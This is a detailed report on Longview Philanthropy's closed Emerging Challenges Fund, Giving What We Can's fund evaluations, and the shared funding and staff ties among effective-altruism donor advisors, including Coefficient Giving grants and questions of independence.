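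This is a good argument if the major donors use the freed money well, so the researchers looked at Longview's work as a whole and how it coordinated with other funders. They saw references to Longview and another funder agreeing on grant sizes and sharing their reasoning, but cautioned that they had not checked detailed examples. They also did not trace what any donor did with money the fund had freed. The evidence supports the claim that Longview coordinates with other funders, but doesn't show how much good a typical small gift achieved.

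The argument also assumes that the small donor and the major donor want similar things. Suppose the nurse cares only about preventing nuclear war, which the institute works on. If the major donor spends the freed $100 on research into whether AI systems can suffer, the nurse has in effect paid for that research. She might reasonably prefer a fund whose other backers share her priorities.

The launch announcement warned that donors with different values might not want to give. Giving What We Can later suggested that they look through Open Philanthropy's grants to see whether they agreed with them. Donors could also check some of Longview's past recommendations, but many were not public.

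Some organisations may benefit from small donors in ways that a major donor can't match. At the launch, Longview and Giving What We Can gave the example of groups that promote longtermist ideas to the public, which might be more effective with many ordinary backers. The same could be true of groups that try to influence legislation. Longview reports that $733,000, more than half of the money listed among the fund's 2024 grants, went to six European civil society organisations for urgent work on the European Union's AI Act. Politicians might trust such groups more if they have thousands of supporters than if they have one rich foreign donor. If so, a gift through the fund could be useful even when a major donor would have given the same amount.

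The fund also supported two groups that Founders Pledge later funded. Longview listed $150,000 in 2024 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's advice on biosecurity and AI policy, and $50,000 for Pacific Forum's unofficial talks between the United States and China.

### Why Longview closed the fund

In November 2025, Longview Philanthropy was still asking the public to give. It said its grantmakers could act on urgent opportunities within days, and that donors would not have to investigate each organisation themselves. It reported that 2,171 donors had contributed $1.5 million that year, an average of about $690, and that the fund had made six grants.

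Less than a year later, Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* announced the closure. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million since 2022. Longview said it had "more than 2,000" donors over its whole life, surprisingly close to the figure for 2025 alone. Either very few earlier donors had stopped giving by then, or donors were counted differently in the two statements.

Longview said that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained time and attention to run well, and that its comparative advantage is in advising major donors. In other words, its staff could do more good by spending that time on major donors, even if they also ran the fund well. The sums support this, since the fund's $1.5 million was at most 3% of the money Longview directed in 2025. One new client giving over $1 million a year could bring in about as much as all the fund's donors together.

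It is less clear how much time the closure saved. Longview was already investigating many of the projects, so much of the fund's extra work would have been selecting suitable ones and reporting to the public. Giving What We Can wrote the reports until it stepped back in November 2023. That decision made the evaluation more impartial but gave Longview more work. Longview did not mention this when it explained the closure, and it thanked Giving What We Can for four years of partnership.

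There was a reasonable case for keeping the Emerging Challenges Fund. It had grown from $175,000 in its first few months to $1.5 million in a year, though it remained tiny compared with GiveWell. It let someone with $500 to give use the same AI grantmakers as a millionaire, whereas Longview's remaining public fund covers only nuclear policy. Some of Longview's AI grants were also made public through the fund, unlike those from the private AI funds.

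Longview's decision seems sensible for an organisation with limited staff. If its major donors would have paid for most of the fund's projects anyway, those projects probably lose little. Small donors lose more, because they can no longer have Longview choose AI grants for them. The public also loses a source of information about Longview's work, and another organisation could not easily replace that.

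### What remains for small donors

Longview suggested that supporters of the Emerging Challenges Fund give to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund instead. It said that it had not evaluated the Risks and Resilience Fund in depth, and that this fund had given some of its money to the Emerging Challenges Fund.

The Risks and Resilience Fund was also about to lose its other recipient, the Long-Term Future Fund. That fund's managers decided to step back and close it because they believed donors had trusted them in particular to use the money as intended. EA Funds, which ran it, opened the Transformative AI Fund with a new team and a similar but narrower purpose. Giving What We Can decided that its old evaluation could not cover the new fund.

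Giving What We Can had hoped to complete several evaluations in this area in 2026, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. It approached eight evaluators, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. Giving What We Can began evaluating that fund and aimed to have results by December 2026, but it had published none by early that month.

The nuclear fund was already on Giving What We Can's donation platform, and would once have qualified for a recommendation because Longview managed it. Giving What We Can later limited its recommendations to funds whose grantmakers it had examined, and it had not examined this fund's. Longview often funds nuclear projects jointly, so the researchers will again have to consider what its partners would have paid without Longview.

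Donations that reached the Risks and Resilience Fund before October 2026 still go to the final grant rounds of the two closing funds. If the nuclear fund passes its evaluation, it will probably get some of the donations received from October onwards, but not all, because Giving What We Can wants to serve donors with different views about which risks matter most. Giving What We Can will hold the rest until it finishes a larger set of evaluations in early 2027.

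The delay is a drawback for donors who want their money to reach projects quickly. In *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity*, Giving What We Can promises to allocate donations every quarter to options its researchers have vetted, but it does not expect to return to that schedule until the second quarter of 2027. The sums are fairly small. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists transfers of $68,672 and £37,835 to the Long-Term Future Fund in June 2026. Waiting for better evidence is reasonable at that scale, especially since donors in a hurry can give directly to other funds.

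If no evaluator passes in 2027, Giving What We Can expects its own researchers to choose where the money goes, with expert advice. That would be a big change for an organisation that has relied on others to investigate charities.

### Founders Pledge's fund still awaits an evaluation

Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund is one of the alternatives on Giving What We Can's platform. Giving What We Can once recommended the fund but stopped when it limited its recommendations to evaluators it had examined, according to its *Founders Pledge* page.

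Giving What We Can had two main reasons for examining the other funds first. It prioritised funds that its donors already used, and the Long-Term Future Fund was their most popular choice for longtermist giving. It also wanted to help other fundraising organisations, many of which had asked about Longview. Because these reasons concern which evaluations would be most useful, the order is not evidence about the quality of Founders Pledge's grants.

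In November 2023, Townsend wrote that Giving What We Can aimed to evaluate Founders Pledge's catastrophic-risk fund the next year. But its *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* covered no funds in that area. Giving What We Can did evaluate Founders Pledge's separate global health fund, and decided not to recommend it. The researchers had found errors in some cost-effectiveness estimates and were unsure how the fund would perform after its senior researcher left. Those findings concern different grants, so they are not an assessment of the catastrophic-risk fund.

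The 2025 round covered only GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, which looks for charities that improve people's wellbeing. For catastrophic risks, Giving What We Can then planned to re-evaluate the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, but both closed before it could.

Giving What We Can has acknowledged that its choice of what to evaluate affects what it recommends, citing Founders Pledge's catastrophic-risk fund as an example. From late 2023 until 2026, it directed donors seeking advice on these risks to Longview's fund or the Long-Term Future Fund, while Founders Pledge's fund could not earn a recommendation. Giving What We Can now calls that fund a promising alternative and a candidate for evaluation, but has not confirmed a date.

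## Shared origins, staff and backers

Giving What We Can's 2023 evaluation remains the most detailed published assessment of Longview's grantmaking, but the two organisations were part of the same charity at the time. Coefficient Giving has helped fund both, as well as Founders Pledge and Generation Pledge. These ties matter to a donor who hears the same advice from two of these organisations, because the second opinion may not add anything to the first.

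### A shared legal home

The charity was Effective Ventures, which provided administrative support to projects connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. It changed its name from the Centre for Effective Altruism as the number of projects grew, according to Giving What We Can's *Announcement renaming of legal entity to Effective Ventures Foundation*, which lists Longview and Giving What We Can among those projects. One charity was therefore legally responsible for both the evaluator and the organisation it was evaluating. Townsend declared this conflict of interest, and nothing in his report suggests the charity interfered.

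The two have since separated. Giving What We Can set up its own British company in January 2024 and registered it as a charity in April, and Effective Ventures stopped running the organisation that August (Giving What We Can, 2024). Longview has its own legal entities in Britain and the United States, according to its page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. Endole's *Longview INC. Ltd*, a page of British company data, lists Simran Dhaliwal as a director. The 2023 evaluation predates these changes. In 2026, Giving What We Can began reviewing Longview's nuclear fund, its first review of a Longview fund since the separation.

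Founders Pledge also had an early link to the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Founders Pledge about $1 million, paid through the Centre, to expand into Germany, France and Sweden and hire a developer. This arrangement is not evidence that the Centre ran Founders Pledge.

### Staff and advisors

The clearest staff move was Christian Ruhl's from Founders Pledge to Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, in June 2025. Until then, he led Founders Pledge's work on catastrophic risks and managed its fund, according to Coefficient Giving's profile *Christian Ruhl*. The profile doesn't mention any later work for Longview, and Longview's November 2026 staff list doesn't include him.

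Ruhl, who used to run the Founders Pledge fund, now works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, Founders Pledge's main partner in that field. His move probably makes the partnership easier, since he knows how Founders Pledge chooses grants. But it also brings Founders Pledge closer to one of the largest funders, even though Founders Pledge calls its independence "a strategic asset" and says it fills gaps where the largest funders are too slow, too constrained by politics or too closely tied to particular actors.

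Matt Lerner, who has led Founders Pledge's research team since 2021, now heads its catastrophic-risk programme. Lerner, his colleague Tom Barnes and Joshua Monrad of Effective Giving were the three people at other advisors who commented on a draft of Giving What We Can's report on Longview. Monrad is now a biosecurity advisor with the OpenAI Foundation and co-founded the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, according to Institute for Progress' *Joshua Monrad*.

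It made sense to ask these reviewers because they knew the field better than the researchers did. But Giving What We Can also planned to evaluate Founders Pledge's fund the following year, so Lerner and Barnes were commenting on its evaluation of a rival fund while expecting it to evaluate their own. That could have made them harsher toward Longview or gentler toward Giving What We Can. The report doesn't show which of their comments Giving What We Can adopted.

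Outside reviewers influenced the standard that Giving What We Can applied. It had first asked whether an evaluator reliably found "the most cost-effective funding opportunities". Reviewers objected that nobody could claim to meet that test if it was taken literally. Giving What We Can explained that it had only meant that no option it had evaluated was clearly better, and reworded the test. The objection was reasonable, though an easier test would also benefit anyone working for an evaluator. Townsend did not name the reviewers who raised the objection. He wrote that outside experts should be consulted earlier in future evaluations.

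Two members of Longview's advisory board also link it to other philanthropic organizations. The investor Luke Ding was an early donor to Founders Pledge, and the 2018 post *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* credits his gifts with an important role in its rapid growth. Taryn Jensen manages relationships at the Giving Pledge, to which Longview has introduced donors. Longview also reports that many of its senior staff have signed Giving What We Can's pledge.

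Longview's ties to Effective Giving and Generation Pledge look much weaker. Its website lists only Giving What We Can and the Giving Pledge as partners. Neither the website nor Open Philanthropy's records of its grants to Longview mentions joint events, referrals or projects with Effective Giving or Generation Pledge. Advisors could still refer donors to one another privately.

Natalie Cargill, Longview's founder, once spoke for an organisation called Effective Giving. In a forum comment about an animal welfare fund whose team she had joined in 2018, she explained how "we" use research when advising donors. She did not say whether she meant the Amsterdam nonprofit that the EA Forum's *Effective Giving (organization)* describes.

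### What Coefficient Giving pays for

Coefficient Giving made all the grants in the table under its old name. The table includes grants for running costs or general support and excludes grants for particular projects.

| Recipient | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Longview | $4.0 million (December 2023), $16.0 million (October 2024) | $20.0 million |
| Founders Pledge | $1.0 million (2016), $5.2 million (2018), $1.5 million (2020), $1.0 million (2021), $2.25 million (2023), $4.0 million (2025) | $15.0 million |
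| Giving What We Can | $600,000 (2021), $785,000 (February 2024), $2.2 million (November 2024) | $3.6 million |
| Generation Pledge | $1.5 million (December 2024) | $1.5 million |

The December 2023 figure for Longview combines four grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support*. Open Philanthropy first listed the October 2024 grant at $15.2 million and later raised it to $16.0 million.

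Open Philanthropy also lists about $2.3 million for Longview's individual projects. These include $770,000 for work on AI policy at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and $225,000 for two events on far-UVC, a type of germ-killing light. Another $595,000 went to a project called "Effective Giving Information Sharing", which Open Philanthropy describes as free research and education about giving, not a partnership with the Amsterdam organisation Effective Giving. Open Philanthropy also gave Effective Ventures $59,000 for an "Effective Giving Summit" in January 2023, but the name doesn't show that the Amsterdam organisation was involved. None of the grants described here went to that organisation.

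How much each advisor depends on the money matters more than the totals. Founders Pledge's latest grant covers 2025 and 2026, according to Founders Pledge (2025) and Good Ventures' *Founders Pledge — General Support (2025)*. Good Ventures is the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. If Founders Pledge spent half the grant in each year, it covered about 17% of the organization's $11.6 million running costs in 2025. Losing the grant would strain its budget, but Founders Pledge could probably survive.

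Giving What We Can looks more exposed. Open Philanthropy's *Giving What We Can — General Support (November 2024)* records a grant of $2.2 million, almost as much as the organisation's running costs for all of 2025, although the grant may have covered a longer period. Giving What We Can's total in the table is also too low, because Good Ventures' *Giving What We Can — General Support (February 2024)* mentions a grant from February 2023 without giving the amount. Open Philanthropy's *Giving What We Can — General Support* records the oldest grant, and Open Philanthropy's *Generation Pledge — General Support* records Generation Pledge's two-year grant.

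Open Philanthropy did not say how many years the $16.0 million for Longview would cover, so it is unclear what share of Longview's budget this represents. Longview has other backers, including Justin Rockefeller, Martin Crowley and Tom Crowley, but its EA Forum page doesn't list the amounts they give.

Longview had relied heavily on a large backer before. By July 2022 it had received $15 million from the Future Fund and only $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to an older EA Forum entry. The Future Fund was the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November. The timing suggests that FTX's collapse led Longview to withdraw its estimate for nuclear grants in December. Open Philanthropy has since given Longview more than the Future Fund did.

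### Can the advisors still disagree?

People in this field have worried about depending on Open Philanthropy's judgement since at least 2018. The animal welfare fund that Cargill joined was adding advisors that year, partly because Open Philanthropy already dominated animal welfare funding and the fund wanted a wider range of views. Cargill addressed this concern in her comment, writing that Effective Giving used research by Open Philanthropy and the evaluator Animal Charity Evaluators for some donors, but that she had done her own research and consulted outside experts when choosing possible grants for the fund.

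Shared sources matter because agreement between advisors is strong evidence only if they reached their views separately. Suppose a donor thinks a proposed grant is equally likely to be good or bad, and two advisors each judge such grants correctly 70% of the time. If they work separately and both approve the grant, the chance that it is good rises to about 84%. If the second advisor just repeats the first one's opinion, the chance stays at 70%. Real advisors fall somewhere between these cases, since they may do their own analysis but consult the same experts and read the same confidential memos.

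One organisation's recommendations could spread quickly to the others. If the six fundraising groups that were open to relying on Longview in 2023 had all done so, seven organisations could have recommended the same grants based on a single investigation.

An advisor that depends on Coefficient Giving for money might also be tempted to save that funder money by recommending projects it would otherwise have supported. Townsend named Open Philanthropy as one of the funders whose money Longview's public fund was likely to displace. There is no evidence that Longview favors such projects, and it tells donors that it looks for projects the largest funders won't fully support. But a client can't easily tell the two kinds of project apart without knowing Coefficient Giving's plans.

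Coefficient Giving now also advises donors, and it seeks some of the same ones as the advisors it funds. Those advisors might hesitate to compete with it or to tell a client that Coefficient Giving's recommendations are weak.

The advisors have good reasons to share their research. If Longview and Founders Pledge each spent two weeks checking the same small think tank, one of them could have spent that time on another project. Sharing what they know also makes it less likely that each waits for the other to fund a project. But it can lead other funders to repeat one funder's mistake, so it makes sense to share facts about a project more freely than verdicts on it. A second advisor can use another funder's reference checks and budget figures and still decide for itself whether the project is worth funding.

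Outside support also removes the need for fees. An advisor that charged a percentage of the money it managed would earn more by keeping money in its accounts, and one that charged by the hour might avoid telling a rich client that a favourite project was poor. When Open Philanthropy funded Founders Pledge in 2018, it hoped staff would spend less time raising money for the organisation and more time securing pledges and helping members give well. Donors benefit from this arrangement, but the advice still isn't free of outside interests, since the advisor has to keep its backers happy.

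The advisors' choice of causes suggests that Coefficient Giving doesn't dictate their programmes. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's website listed AI, biosecurity, forecasting and building up the field as its areas of work on catastrophic risk, but not nuclear weapons or climate change. Longview and Founders Pledge both run nuclear programmes, and Founders Pledge's largest recommended grant went to a climate group. Giving What We Can has criticised organisations that share its funder, including Longview, and it declined to recommend Founders Pledge's global health fund.

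The advisors' independence is harder to judge on AI than on nuclear policy, where they have shown that they will work outside their funder's main priorities. Coefficient Giving has its own AI programme, and it supports Longview from a budget for expanding the community of people who work on catastrophic risks. Because Longview reports privately, outsiders cannot see how often it backs projects that Coefficient Giving has turned down. A donor should therefore treat agreement between the two about an AI project as weaker evidence than two separate investigations would provide.

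### What the advisors could disclose

A donor considering a grant would benefit most from knowing where the idea came from and what other funders think of it. The advisor could say whether Coefficient Giving has funded the project, turned it down or is still considering it, and whether anyone involved in the recommendation has worked for the recipient or given it money.

Longview already records some of this. Townsend saw one file on a project that another funder had referred to Longview, and a second file that discussed possible conflicts of interest. Some details may be too sensitive to publish, but Longview could share them privately with the donor being asked to pay.

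It would also help donors to know what share of an advisor's budget each large backer provides, how long the support lasts and whether it comes with conditions. Coefficient Giving publishes the size of its grants, but a donor also needs the advisor's budget to calculate the share. Founders Pledge publishes its costs, so a donor can estimate the share there.

The most direct test of each advisor's independence would be a record of its disagreements with Coefficient Giving. Each advisor could report how many projects it funded after Coefficient Giving declined them, and how many it rejected that Coefficient Giving supported. Even anonymous totals would be useful. Giving What We Can could ask for these figures in its evaluation of Longview's nuclear fund and publish its own funding from Coefficient Giving alongside the results.
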